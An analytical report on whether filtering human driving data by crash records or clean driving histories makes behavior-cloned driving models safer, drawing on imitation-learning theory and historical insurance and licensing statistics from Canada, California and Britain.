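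Trips also differ for reasons other than the driver's usual habits, such as drink or fatigue, so C could be larger for trips than for people. But for the episode filter to match the 12% in the table, C would have to be about 3,600, as it would be if one trip in 3,600 carried all the risk. Some of the variation also comes from weather and traffic, and dropping trips made on icy roads lowers the average risk in the data without teaching the clone to drive any better on ice.

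The table gives the average risk of the remaining drivers, which may differ from the clone's risk. Russo notes that when the data come from several policies, the situation s may have to include the history of the trip. A model given the last few minutes can distinguish a tailgater's trip from a careful driver's, and will tend to continue in the same style. A model given only the present moment may switch between styles within a trip. If driving safely depends on several consistent choices, this could be worse than either driver.

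### Getting more out of the same crashes

Repeating a weak filter can strengthen it. Each round trains a clone, lets it drive, drops the drives that crash and trains a new clone on the rest. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of problems, this process converges to the best policy that uses only actions found in the original data. For a single decision, the probability of choosing action a after k rounds is proportional to π₀(a) × Q(a)ᵏ, where π₀(a) is the action's original probability and Q(a) is its chance of success.

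In the two-action example, each round multiplies the odds of the safer action by 0.9999/0.9997. After 1,000 rounds the policy picks that action 55% of the time, the same share that the person filter reached in one step with drivers who had faced the choice 1,000 times. Reaching 90% would take about 11,000 rounds, each with enough new driving to record more crashes. Brun and Sun say the method is slow compared with standard algorithms, but they also think its small steps make it stable. An action that no demonstrator took stays at zero probability no matter how many rounds there are.

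The crashes themselves say far more about the two actions than the successful trips do. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, give the matching formula for failed episodes:

π₋(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × (1 − Q(s, a)) / (1 − V(s)).

In the example, 75% of crashes follow the riskier action, while successful trips are split almost evenly between the two actions. A filter discards this information, but contrastive training uses it. It raises the probability of actions from successful episodes relative to actions from failed ones until their log-probabilities differ by a margin δ, which the developer sets. With only the contrastive term and a margin of 1, the policy would pick the safer action 73% of the time, and crash risk would fall by 23%.

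The crashes affect only the direction in which the policy moves, because the margin sets how far it moves. If most of the recorded crashes happened to follow the safer action, the policy would move just as far in the wrong direction. The chance of that is 2% with ten crashes at this choice and 16% with three. A company with ten crashes in all its data, spread over many kinds of situations, would usually have at most one for any given choice.

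Sarangi and Sinha show that for single decisions, combining imitation of successes with a contrastive term does at least as well as imitation alone if the margin and the weight on imitation are large enough. They tested this on a model that retrieves passages of text, a task where success is common. An early version of the model had an average reward of 0.53. Imitating successes raised it to 0.65, and the combination raised it to 0.68. The guarantee does not hold for sequences of decisions, such as driving. They construct a case in which no choice of margin and weight beats imitation alone.

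### When imitation copies luck

Several researchers have warned that imitating good outcomes can make a policy worse. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) use a gambling game with three actions, which the demonstrators choose equally often. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles, one of which gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A developer who wants a reward of 1 keeps only the episodes that achieved it. Two-thirds of these come from the safe action and one-third from that gamble, so a policy cloned from them takes the gamble a third of the time and averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or about −0.17. More data would not change this, because the filter keeps the gamble's wins and discards its losses.

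The same thing happened in a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. A model that imitated winning games won about 60% of the time, and it did no better with 5 million frames of data than with 5% of that. Paster and colleagues instead grouped episodes by behavior, choosing groups that carry no information about chance events, and labeled each episode with its group's average result. This method won about 80% of the time. For crashes, it would mean labeling each drive with the crash rate of its driving style.

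Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) give a starker example in *Dichotomy of Control*, where one action pays 100 with probability 0.01 and another always pays 10. Imitating the episodes with the highest return selects the first action, which pays only 1 on average. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) prove in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that conditioning on returns finds a nearly optimal policy if the environment is almost deterministic and the desired return is common enough in the data. Driving fits the first condition poorly, because whether a tailgater crashes depends on what the car ahead does.

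Russo replies that imitation does harm in such cases because the label differs from the objective. In the gambling game, the objective is the average reward, but the label records only whether the reward was 1, so a small loss and a ruinous one get the same label. If the label is the objective itself, luck weakens the signal but can't reverse it. An action that leads to more crashes always has a smaller share of the crash-free trips than of all trips.

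The two sides also compare the clone with different baselines. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use the best success rate it could achieve, while Russo uses the demonstrators' success rate. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with the paper's general probability set to 1%, a good action succeeds 99% of the time but demonstrators take it only 1% of the time, and their usual action succeeds 1% of the time. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so the clone takes each one half of the time and succeeds 50% of the time. That is far below the achievable 99% but far above the demonstrators' 2%.

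If a developer only wants fewer recorded crashes, the episode filter is therefore harmless in theory, though nearly useless. It may not be harmless if the developer also cares how severe the crashes are, because a label that counts a scraped bumper and a death as the same failure could favor actions that lead to fewer but worse crashes. The person filter also needs records that aren't biased by differences in mileage or reporting.

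### Choosing a more frequent label

Since the effect of a filter grows with the frequency of the event, a developer might use a surrogate label, such as hard braking. Russo has an exact formula for what this does in a given situation. Compared with filtering on the true harm, the improvement in true safety changes by a factor of

√(action-influence of the surrogate / action-influence of the harm) × correlation.

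The correlation is between the two labels' ratings of the available actions. The first factor measures how much more sharply the surrogate distinguishes between actions than the harm label does, and the second measures how well the two labels agree.

Suppose that in the two-action example hard braking is 100 times as common as crashing, so that it follows the safer action 1% of the time and the riskier one 3% of the time. The first factor is then 102. The correlation is 1, because there are only two actions and the one with more hard braking also has more crashes. Filtering on hard braking therefore lowers crash risk by 0.51%, compared with 0.005% for filtering on crashes. With many actions and a correlation of 0.3, filtering on hard braking would still lower crash risk 31 times as much as filtering on crashes. Hard braking would be the better label to filter on at any correlation above about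 0.01.

A negative correlation is dangerous because the first factor magnifies harm as much as benefit. If alert drivers brake hard to avoid crashes that inattentive drivers have, filtering out hard braking could remove the behavior that prevents crashes. In the example, reversing the surrogate's ranking of the two actions would raise crash risk by 0.51%.

A stricter cutoff on a score can turn a useful surrogate into a harmful one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a common filter that keeps only the top few percent of episodes by total reward. Russo simulated a similar rule with 100 slot-machine arms. One arm pays 0.9 on average with little variation, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. As the cutoff rises, the rule at first favors the reliable arm, and the policy does much better than one learned from a label that accurately reflects average reward. Beyond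 a certain point, the rule favors the volatile arms because they produce the highest payoffs, and the policy becomes worse than random choice.

### Errors that no filter removes

The person filter keeps or drops all of a driver's behavior together. If one driver is careful at junctions but tailgates on highways, and another does the reverse, the filter can't keep only the careful driving of each. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) describes a related failure in methods that condition on the return of a whole episode, which can't in general combine the good parts of different episodes. Weighting individual actions by their estimated quality, another method in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, avoids this problem, but there are too few crashes to estimate the quality of most actions.

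Careful drivers may also act on information that the model doesn't have. A driver might slow down after seeing brake lights through the windows of the car ahead, while the camera on the driver's own car records only an empty gap. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a driving example to show that behavior cloning can perform worse than the expert when hidden factors influence the demonstrations. Choosing safer drivers won't add the missing information to the model's data, and safer drivers may well rely on it more.

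The most serious problem, described in *Physical AI*, is that small mistakes lead a clone into unfamiliar situations. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) traces this to the assumption in ordinary statistical learning that each example is drawn independently from the same distribution. A driving model breaks this assumption because each action affects what it sees next.

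Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε in each second of a trip lasting T seconds. If it recovers at once, it spends about εT seconds in error. If each mistake instead leads to unfamiliar situations where it keeps making mistakes until the trip ends, it spends about εT²/2 seconds in error. For a 20-minute trip and an ε of 1 in 100,000, the average time in error is 0.012 seconds with immediate recovery and 7.2 seconds without recovery. Real clones fall in between, depending on how well the data cover recoveries.

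Better demonstrators don't close this gap. *LEAD* (2025) trained driving models to imitate a rule-based expert in a simulator. The expert had none of the careless habits that a filter on human drivers is meant to remove, and it had been changed to rely less on information the models lacked. The models still drove worse than the expert, which the paper attributes largely to compounding errors and an inability to recover after leaving the route.

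A developer also cannot rule out the problem by checking how well the clone predicts recorded actions. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, calls low prediction error necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. Russo's bound shows how weak this evidence is for rare harms. If a trained clone's prediction loss over a whole trip exceeds that of the exact filtered policy by Δ, their success rates differ by at most √(MΔ/2), where M measures how much more often the exact policy would meet some situation than the successful recordings contain it. Even if M is 1, its lowest possible value, Δ would have to be below about two billionths to guarantee a difference smaller than the average crash rate of 3.3 per 100,000 trips, and no realistic test could confirm that.

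Filtering can make M larger. Removing trips that end in a crash scales the frequency of each situation by the chance of getting out of it safely. If a type of skid ends in a crash 99% of the time, only about one in a hundred recordings of it remain. Those recordings show recoveries worth imitating, but a model may need many more examples to learn from them. Training on only the parts of crashed trips before the driver's mistake would not help here, because the clone needs examples of what to do after the mistake.

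DAgger, the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, trains the policy in rounds. In each round, the current policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and the developer adds these situations and actions to the training data. Reinforcement learning also exposes the policy to the results of its own actions. Both methods require the policy to drive, usually in a simulator, whereas a filter can only select from what people have already done.

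## Evidence from insurance and licensing records

Selecting drivers with clean records works only to the extent that past crashes predict later ones. Insurers and licensing agencies can measure this by following drivers with clean records and counting how often they crash afterward. The most useful data come from Canada in the 1950s and from California between 1961 and 1998. In both places, drivers with three clean years later had only 7% to 8% fewer crashes or claims than the average driver.

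### Clean years in Canada

Bailey and Simon used their imaginary population to help explain real claims from Canada's merit rating plan, which set premiums by the number of years since a driver's last accident. Their data cover almost every insurer in the country for policy years 1957 and 1958. They compared claims per dollar of premium rather than claims per car, after converting all premiums to a common rate. This roughly adjusts for location, since insurers already charged more where accidents were common.

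The largest class, cars used for pleasure with no male driver under 25, had 3.3 million car-years and 288,019 claims. Drivers with at least one clean year made 4.6% fewer claims than the class average, those with at least two made 6.8% fewer, and those with at least three made 8.0% fewer. These percentages are also the credibilities, because a clean record lowers the estimated risk by a fraction Z. For drivers with at least three clean years, the cost of claims was 8.9% below average, since their claims were also slightly cheaper. Drivers who had an accident within the past year or had only just got a license made 48% more claims than average.

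| Class | Claims per car per year | Credibility, 1 clean year | 2 years | 3 years | Implied C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, no male driver under 25 | 0.087 | 0.046 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.33 |
| Pleasure, male under 25 who is not the main driver | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.20 |
| Business use | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.20 |
| Unmarried owner or main driver under 25 | 0.162 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.099 | 0.23 |
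| Married owner or main driver under 25 | 0.110 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.19 |

The last column shows the spread in risk that would produce the three-year credibility in the gamma model. If drivers differed equally in risk within every class, credibility would rise with the claim rate. Business drivers made 1.6 times as many claims as the largest class, yet three clean years lowered their expected claims by the same 8%. Bailey and Simon attribute this to the narrower definitions of the smaller classes, whose drivers differ less, so that a driver's record adds less information.

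### Why the second and third years added less

Hazam (1960), in *Discussions of Papers Read at the November 1959 Meeting*, applied the ordinary credibility formula to the largest class. If one clean year has a credibility of 0.046, the formula predicts 0.088 for two years and 0.126 for three. The observed figures were 0.068 and 0.080, so the third year added only about a third as much credibility as predicted.

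Bailey and Simon thought that drivers moving in and out of the class explained part of the shortfall. The rest, they suggested, might arise because individual drivers' risk changes over time or because the distribution of risk is strongly skewed, with a few drivers far riskier than most. Mahler (1987), in *Discussion of Paper Published in Volume LXXII*, illustrates changing risk with a woman who drives only to church on Sundays. If she switches to a church farther away, her old record becomes a poorer guide to her risk. Mahler fitted a model in which every driver's risk drifts over time. It reproduces the Canadian figures for the largest class if the correlation between a driver's risk in one year and the next is only 0.56. With that correlation, no clean record, however long, could lower the estimate of a driver's risk by more than 9.4%.

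Another actuary, Glenn Meyers, suggested that conditions outside the driver's control add uncertainty that more data cannot remove. This leads to the credibility formula Z = N/(JN + K), where J is greater than 1, so Z can never exceed 1/J. In Mahler's fit, that limit is 12.7% for the largest class. Mahler thought it more natural to assume that risk drifts over successive years, although both formulas fit about equally well.

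The number of drivers in each group suggests that the cause may be simpler. About 8.2% of car-years in the largest class belonged to drivers in the bottom group, nearly all of whom must have had an accident in the past year. If risk were stable and the records complete, drivers whose last accident was in the year before that should have accounted for roughly another 7% of car-years, but they accounted for only 4.9%. Either the records missed many older accidents or many of the drivers who had them had left the class. If the records missed accidents, some of those drivers would have been placed in the group with three clean years, making a long record look less informative than it is.

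The figures for young drivers have a different flaw. Mahler points out that only drivers who have been licensed for at least three years can have three clean years. The clean group therefore leaves out the newest drivers, who tend to be worse than average. This exaggerates the value of three clean years in the classes with many new drivers.

### A mistaken figure for California

A later paper, *The Credibility of a Single Private Passenger Driver* (Mahler, 1991), analyzed the accident records of 54,165 California drivers over nine years, 1961 to 1963 and 1969 to 1974. The correlation between a driver's accident counts in adjacent years averaged 0.035 for men and 0.031 for women. If risk is stable, this correlation equals the credibility of one year's record, because both are V/(V + S), where V is the variance of true risk between people and S is the variance due to luck in a single year.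 One year of data should therefore have a credibility of about 3%.

Mahler's table gives 16.8% for men and 15.7% for women. The three-year figures are 37.6% and 35.7%, which would make a clean record several times as informative as it was in Canada.

The error is in how the paper estimates V from two sums of squares. The within-driver sum measures how far each year's count is from that driver's own average, and the between-driver sum measures how far drivers' averages are from the overall average. Even if all drivers had the same true risk, their nine-year averages would differ by chance. Standard analysis of variance subtracts this chance variation, as follows.

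| Step | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drivers | 30,293 | 23,872 |
| Within-driver sum of squares | 17,555 | 7,193 |
| Divided by 8 × drivers, which estimates S | 0.0724 | 0.0377 |
| Between-driver sum of squares | 2,815 | 1,092 |
| Divided by (drivers − 1), which estimates S + 9V | 0.0929 | 0.0457 |
| Difference divided by 9, which estimates V | 0.00228 | 0.00090 |
| One-year credibility, V/(V + S) | 3.05% | 2.33% |

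Mahler instead divided both sums by 8 × (drivers − 1) and treated the second result, 0.0116 for men, as the variance between drivers, though most of it is due to luck. If every driver had exactly the same risk, this method would still give one year of data a credibility of about 11%, when it should be zero. Mahler then added the covariance between years, about 0.0025 for men, to this variance, which already includes it. The result is (0.0116 + 0.0025)/(0.0116 + 0.0724), or 16.8%.

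Later accidents among the same drivers confirm the lower figures. *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents* (Venezian 1990) tabulates these drivers' accidents in 1969–71 against those in 1972–74. Men with no accidents in the first period had 8% fewer accidents than the average man in the second, and women had 6% fewer than the average woman. These differences are close to the roughly 9% and 7% that the corrected one-year credibilities imply for three years.

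The mistake does not affect Mahler's correlations, which show how long differences in risk last. For men, the correlation fell from 0.035 between adjacent years to 0.026 between years 13 apart. For women, it fell further, from 0.031 to 0.013. An accident from ten years ago is therefore still evidence about a driver, though weak, like any single year's record.

### How clean drivers did later

The California Department of Motor Vehicles continued to follow a 1% sample of the state's drivers. *An Inventory of California Driver Accident Risk Factors* (Gebers, 2003) reports results for about 185,000 people who had licenses throughout 1993–1998. The next table compares these results with the older data and with a British study of insurance policies, *Some Analyses of Car Insurance Claim-Rates* (Munden, 1962). The last column compares the clean group with all drivers in the same data, not just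 with those who crashed.

| Data | Requirement for a clean record | Share of drivers who met it | Later crashes or claims, compared with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, largest class, 1957–58 | No accident in 3 years | 82% (by premium) | 8% fewer |
| California, 1969–74 | No accident in 3 years | 87% | 8% fewer |
| California, 1993–98 | No accident in 3 years | 87% | 7% fewer |
| California, 1990–98 | No accident in 6 years | 76% | 13% fewer |
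| British men, policies up to 1955 | No claim in 5 years | 62% | 20% fewer |

In California, doubling the record from three years to six nearly doubled the discount, as the ordinary formula predicts. This counts against the low ceilings in the Canadian fits. It also means a company that can get longer records should do so, if it can accept losing a quarter of its demonstrators.

In the gamma model, the California results correspond to a C of about 0.5 to 0.6. At those values, three clean years at today's US rate of police-reported crashes would lower a driver's expected risk by 6% to 8%, compared with 12% if C were 1. The newest of these records ends in 1998. Cars and phones have changed a great deal since then, but the crash rate has changed less. California drivers averaged 0.052 reported accidents each in 1998, close to the national figure of 0.0456 for 2024.

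The later crashes give a lower C than the spread of accident counts within a single period. Venezian subtracted the mean from the variance, as in the Australian example, and the results imply a C of 0.78 for the California drivers and between 1.1 and 1.2 for North Carolina drivers in three age groups above 25. Some of that spread must come from temporary differences, and a record is useful for choosing demonstrators only if it reflects lasting differences.

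Venezian also tested directly whether differences in risk last, using a method from the actuary Ove Lundberg. If each person's risk stays in the same proportion to the average, about half of the people who had exactly two accidents over two periods should have had one in each period, however widely people differ. The California data were consistent with this, but the North Carolina data, which covered over 2.5 million drivers, were not. Of the 8,159 North Carolina drivers aged 60 or over who had two accidents in four years, 3,878 had one in each half, compared with the 4,079 predicted. A rough calculation from these counts gives a correlation of about 0.8 between a driver's risk in one two-year period and the next. Risk therefore changes, but much more slowly than in the drifting model that fits the Canadian data.

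### The dispute over accident proneness

Accident proneness means a lasting tendency to have more accidents than other people would under the same conditions. The British statisticians Major Greenwood and Udny Yule took up the idea in 1920, using accident counts from munitions factories. Accidents were more concentrated in a few workers than expected under a Poisson distribution. Workers might have differed in risk from the start, or having an accident might have changed a worker's later risk. Greenwood and Yule found that a gamma distribution of individual risk fitted the counts well.

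Venezian notes, however, that quite different models lead to exactly the same distribution of counts, so a good fit does not show which model is right. In 1998, 5% of California drivers had all of the state's reported accidents, but something very similar would have happened if all drivers had been equally careful, so this concentration does not show that some drivers are more careful than others.

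Following the same people over time gives better evidence. Peck, McBride and Coppin (1971), in *The distribution and prediction of driver accident frequencies*, found that California drivers' accident counts in different periods were correlated, and concluded that drivers differ in "accident liability or proneness". But the counts would also be correlated if some people simply drove more than others, year after year. Researchers have since disagreed largely about how much of the difference remains when people drive the same distance in the same conditions.

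Munden studied the claims of 1,009 British policyholders who had stayed with one insurer for at least six years. Those who claimed in their first year made 0.336 claims each in their second year, compared with 0.131 for the others. After the fifth year the rates were 0.178 and 0.113. Regression to the mean can't explain the first group's decline, because it would all have happened between the first year and the second. Munden argued that a fall in mileage was unlikely to explain such a large improvement either, so some of these drivers must have started out accident-prone and then become more careful or skilled.

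In a note printed with the paper, the journal's editors warned that without data on mileage, a conclusion that proneness alone was responsible "must be suspect". Munden had no mileage figures, but compared drivers who used their cars in similar ways. Among private motorists, those who had claimed in the first year went on to make 1.9 times as many claims as those who had not. The ratio was 1.7 for business users and 1.2 for traveling salesmen, though only seven of the salesmen had claimed in their first year. This suggests that type of use does not explain the whole difference, but mileage varies a good deal even among private motorists.

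Venezian explains that if drivers differ mainly in how far they drive, taking licenses away from people with many accidents does little good, because somebody else may drive those miles at the same risk. Similarly, if people with clean records drive less but no more carefully, a developer's clone of them will be no safer per mile. The 7% to 8% in the table is a difference per driver, and the part that comes from careful driving is probably smaller.

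### Traffic convictions as a predictor

Traffic convictions are more common than crashes, which makes them a possible surrogate label. Gebers uses a slightly wider count, citations, which also includes tickets dismissed after the driver attended traffic school and failures to appear in court. Over three years, 31% of California drivers had at least one citation and 14% had at least one accident.

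Citations in 1993–95 had a correlation of 0.096 with accidents in 1996–98, compared with 0.074 for earlier accidents. Gebers and Peck (1994), in *An Inventory of California Driver Accident Risk Factors*, had already reported a slight advantage for citations in older data. The best predictor Gebers tested, with a correlation of 0.103, was the state's point system, which combines convictions with accidents for which the driver was at least partly responsible. None of these measures comes close to predicting what an individual will do, and citations account for less than 1% of the variance in later accidents.

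| Filter on 1993–95 records | Share of drivers dropped | Fall in average accidents, 1996–98 | Fall per 1% of drivers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accidents for which the driver was responsible | 4% | 3% | 0.7% |
| No accidents | 13% | 7% | 0.5% |
| No citations | 33% | 17% | 0.5% |
| No points | 35% | 19% | 0.5% |

Citations predict later accidents better than past accidents do because they are more common, although a single citation predicts less than a single accident. Drivers with one citation had 1.41 times as many later accidents as drivers with no citations, while the ratio for one past accident was 1.51. The gap is wider in a regression that includes both counts along with age, sex, type of license and medical conditions, where each citation multiplies expected accidents by 1.13 and each accident by 1.34. The regression also illustrates the Canadian point about finer classes, since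 each event on the record adds less once the model includes other information about the driver.

Citations predict the accidents a driver causes better than they predict accidents overall. People with four or more citations later had 2.29 times as many accidents as people with none, and 3.58 times as many accidents for which they were responsible. Developers most want to keep drivers who cause accidents out of the data, so filtering by citations may improve a clone's driving more than the fall in total accidents suggests.

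Records of accidents for which the driver was responsible had a correlation of only 0.051 with later accidents. Counting all accidents predicts better, which Gebers calls contrary to intuition. The table suggests this is because very few drivers had a responsible accident on record. That was partly because an investigating officer had to assign responsibility. Per driver dropped, however, a responsible accident was somewhat more informative than an accident of any kind. A company that can discard only a few demonstrators would therefore do well to start with these drivers, but removing 4% of people can't change the average much.

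More serious offenses were a poor predictor of later accidents. Drivers with one major citation, such as for drunk driving or hit-and-run, had only 1.11 times as many later accidents as drivers with none. Gebers suggests that jail and license suspensions keep repeat offenders' accident rates down. If so, the low figure is no evidence that they drive well when they are on the road.

A developer who checks a surrogate label against crashes should use crashes from a later period, because a check within one period would overstate how well the label identifies people who will go on driving safely. Gebers found a correlation of 0.213 between citations and accidents counted over the same six years, but only 0.146 when the citations came from one six-year period and the accidents from the next. Some of the difference probably arises because police write tickets at crash scenes, and some because people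 drive more, or worse, in some years than in others.

### Who has the later crashes

Drivers with clean records have most of the later crashes because most drivers have clean records. In California, people with no accidents in 1993–95 made up 87% of all drivers and 80% of the drivers in accidents over the next three years. Of the 333 drivers with three or more accidents in 1993–95, two-thirds had none in the following three years, though the group averaged more than three times as many accidents per driver as those with clean records.

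Gebers also estimated how many accidents would still happen if everyone with an accident in the past two years stopped driving. Since most accidents involve more than one driver, Gebers assigned each accident to the driver with the worst record. This tends to overstate the policy's effect, because it assumes that the accident would not have happened without that driver. Even so, 76.5% of the next year's accidents would remain. Removing everyone with a citation would leave 49.2% of accidents but take 35% of drivers off the road.

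For a company filtering demonstrators, the total number of crashes matters less than the average risk of the demonstrators it keeps. The California filter on accidents reduced that average risk by only 7%.

### What no-claims discounts assume

A no-claims discount lowers a driver's premium after each year without a claim. A bonus-malus system also adds surcharges for drivers who claim, and moves drivers up and down a price scale as their records change. These systems can make clean drivers look much safer than they are. In the Canadian plan, drivers with three, two and one clean years paid 65%, 80% and 90% of what drivers with an accident in the past year paid. These prices were close to the actual claim rates in the largest class, which were 62%, 80% and 90% of the rate for drivers with an accident in the past year. But the drivers with three clean years, who got a 35% discount, made only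 8% fewer claims than average. The discount was large because it was measured against the small group who had just had an accident.

Hazam judged that many American insurance plans of the time offered bigger discounts than the Canadian results could justify, and doubted that counting convictions as well as claims would justify the difference.

A scale of this kind assumes that differences between drivers last, which the follow-up data broadly support. The Canadian plan also assumed that only the time since the last accident matters, but in California the number of accidents mattered too. Compared with drivers who had no accidents in three years, those with one later had 1.5 times as many accidents, those with two had 2.1 times as many, and those with three or more had 3.3 times as many. A scale also assumes that prices don't change the behavior it measures, but some drivers pay for small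 repairs themselves to keep their discount, and others may drive less when insurance costs more.

Insurers can use weak predictions because they need only the average for each group to be right. They can charge a driver with one accident 50% more than a driver with none and keep both as customers, even though most drivers who pay the higher price will have no accident that year. The person filter discards everything the driver recorded because of the same modest difference. A developer could follow the insurers more closely by giving such drivers' demonstrations less weight in training, which would keep more of the data but reduce the average risk by less.

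## Differences in exposure and in what gets recorded

Only part of the 7% to 8% advantage of clean drivers in Canada and California comes from careful driving, which a clone can learn. The rest comes from how far, where and when people drive, and whether anyone records their crashes.

### How mileage distorts the filter

Suppose one driver has a true risk of 4 crashes per million miles and drives 5,000 miles a year. Over three years, this driver can expect 0.06 crashes and has a 94% chance of a clean record. A second driver is safer, with 3 crashes per million miles, but drives 20,000 miles a year and so has only an 84% chance of a clean record. The person filter is therefore more likely to keep the worse driver, and dropping the better one removes four times as much data as dropping the worse one. The table also includes a professional driver who is safer than either.

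| Driver | Crashes per million miles | Miles per year | Expected crashes in 3 years | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 4 | 5,000 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Regular | 3 | 20,000 | 0.18 | 84% |
| Professional | 2 | 60,000 | 0.36 | 70% |

A filter lowers the average risk per mile only if the drivers it drops account for a larger share of the crashes than of the miles. If a company has equal numbers of these three drivers, the filter drops 24% of the expected crashes but 26% of the miles. The average risk of the remaining data rises from 2.35 to 2.41 crashes per million miles, so the company would do better not to filter.

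Real drivers also differ in how carefully they drive, so the net effect depends on how much mileage varies. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Impact of Distance Driven* (Boucher and Turcotte, 2020) uses data from about 27,000 Ontario policyholders whose cars carried telematics devices, which log when and how far a car travels. After a rough adjustment for differences in contract length, the variance of yearly distance in this data is about 0.3 times the square of its mean.

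If mileage varied that much in California, and accidents were proportional to distance, drivers with three clean years would drive about 4% less than average. They had 7% fewer accidents, so they would have only 3% fewer per mile. If accidents instead rose with the square root of distance, these drivers would drive about 2% less than average and have 5% fewer accidents per mile. Both figures assume that mileage is otherwise unrelated to how carefully people drive.

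### Why crashes rise more slowly than miles

People who drive twice as far usually crash less than twice as often. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, combined four studies, including one by Langford and colleagues, that grouped drivers by yearly distance. The typical driver covered 1,500 kilometers a year in the lowest group and 22,000 in the highest. On Elvik's fitted curve, people who drive 15 times as far have only 2.4 times as many accidents, so those who drive least have about six times as many accidents per kilometer as those who drive most.

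Janke (1991), a researcher at the California Department of Motor Vehicles, warned that accidents per mile exaggerate the risk of groups who drive little, such as teenagers and the elderly. Researchers call this low-mileage bias. Janke's explanation was that people who drive little do much of their driving on congested city streets, while people who drive a lot cover most of their miles on freeways, where driving is simpler.

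This difference in roads could account for the whole pattern. Suppose two equally careful drivers each average 5 crashes per million miles in the city and 1.5 on highways. One drives 5,000 city miles a year and can expect 0.025 crashes. The other drives the same city miles plus 15,000 highway miles and can expect 0.0475. The second driver covers four times the distance with 1.9 times the crashes, which is less than half as many per mile.

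*If you double your mileage do you double your accident risk* lists three other possible explanations. People may become safer through practice, poor drivers may avoid driving, and people who drive a lot may take extra care because they know they are more exposed. Any of these would make high-mileage drivers better demonstrators, whereas safer roads would not.

Another objection to low-mileage bias is that the early studies relied on drivers' own estimates of their mileage. Suppose two equally safe people each drive 10,000 miles a year, but one reports 5,000 and the other 20,000. Dividing their crashes by the reported miles makes the first look four times as dangerous as the second. Random errors in reported mileage can therefore make low-mileage drivers appear to crash more per mile even when they don't.

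The curve also appears in telematics data, which don't rely on self-reported mileage. *Exposure as duration and distance in telematics motor insurance* (Boucher, Côté and Guillén, 2017) found that expected claims level off beyond a certain distance driven. *Unraveling the predictive power of telematics data in car insurance pricing* (Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens, 2017) studied 10,406 young Belgian drivers who covered 297 million kilometers and made 1,481 at-fault claims. Its models fitted worse when they assumed claims were proportional either to distance or to time insured. So errors in self-reported mileage may have exaggerated the curve, but they did not create all of it.

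Boucher and Turcotte then asked whether the curve describes what happens when one person drives more. They used a fixed-effects model, which compares each driver's claims across contract periods with different distances driven, so anything constant about the driver cancels out. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking with Telematics Data* (2021), a set of slides on this work, gives a driver's relative risk as roughly 0.25 + km/15,000, which is close to a straight line. *How much telematics information do insurers need for claim classification?* (2021) describes this result as refuting the "learning effect" that earlier papers had proposed.

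The table compares these findings with those of *Driver mileage and accident involvement* (2022). According to that review, most studies of the question are weak, but the few with better statistical controls agree on a roughly square-root relationship between mileage and accidents.

| Comparison | Source | Extra crashes when distance doubles | Crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to distance | None (baseline) | 100% | Unchanged |
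| One driver, going from 10,000 to 20,000 km | Casualty Actuarial Society | 73% | 14% lower |
| Different drivers, better-controlled studies | *Driver mileage and accident involvement* | 41% | 29% lower |
| Different drivers, four studies combined | Elvik | 25% | 38% lower |

Drivers with no claims or only one contract period contribute nothing to the fixed-effects estimate. By a rough count from the averages in the paper, at most 2,100 of the 27,000 policyholders affect it. The sample is also unusual because, as Boucher and Turcotte note, initial discounts attracted many young or risky drivers.

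If the result is right, most of the curve comes from differences between people who drive a lot and people who drive little. In the slides, people who drive more than 60,000 kilometers a year have a lower risk per kilometer than those who drive about 40,000. But a fixed-effects model cannot separate a driver's skill from the roads that driver always uses, so it doesn't settle whether high-mileage drivers are worth copying.

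The safer-roads explanation has exceptions too. *Are rural older drivers subject to low‐mileage bias?* used GPS diaries from 60 rural drivers aged 54 to 92 and found that those who drove more did a larger share of their driving on urban streets. In Verbelen and colleagues' models that combine telematics with policy information, a larger share of motorway driving is associated with more claims, although longer average trips are associated with fewer.

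### What the clone loses

People who drive in hard conditions crash more often, so a person filter removes more of them. Verbelen and colleagues found higher claim rates among people who did more of their driving in towns, in the evening or at night. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) also links night driving to more claims, and Guillen, Nielsen and colleagues confirmed the effect of urban driving.

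Suppose a company records day-shift and night-shift workers who all drive 20,000 miles a year with equal care. The day drivers have 3 crashes per million miles, and the night drivers have 6 because conditions are more dangerous. After three years, 84% of the day drivers and 70% of the night drivers have clean records. If night driving makes up 10% of the data, keeping only drivers with clean records reduces its share to 8.5%. With ten-year records, its share falls to 5.7%. Filtering on longer records identifies careful drivers better, but it also removes more of the driving in difficult conditions.

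In the ten-year case, the average crash risk in the data falls by 4%, although every driver is equally careful. The company's clone would have learned from driving of the same quality but with fewer examples at night, so it would be more likely to meet unfamiliar situations at night. The company might mistake the lower average risk for an improvement.

Giving each remaining night trip about 1.8 times the weight of a day trip would restore the original balance, but the data would still lack the situations that only the discarded drivers had met. A company could avoid most of the loss by comparing night drivers only with other night drivers and keeping the same share of night drivers as of day drivers.

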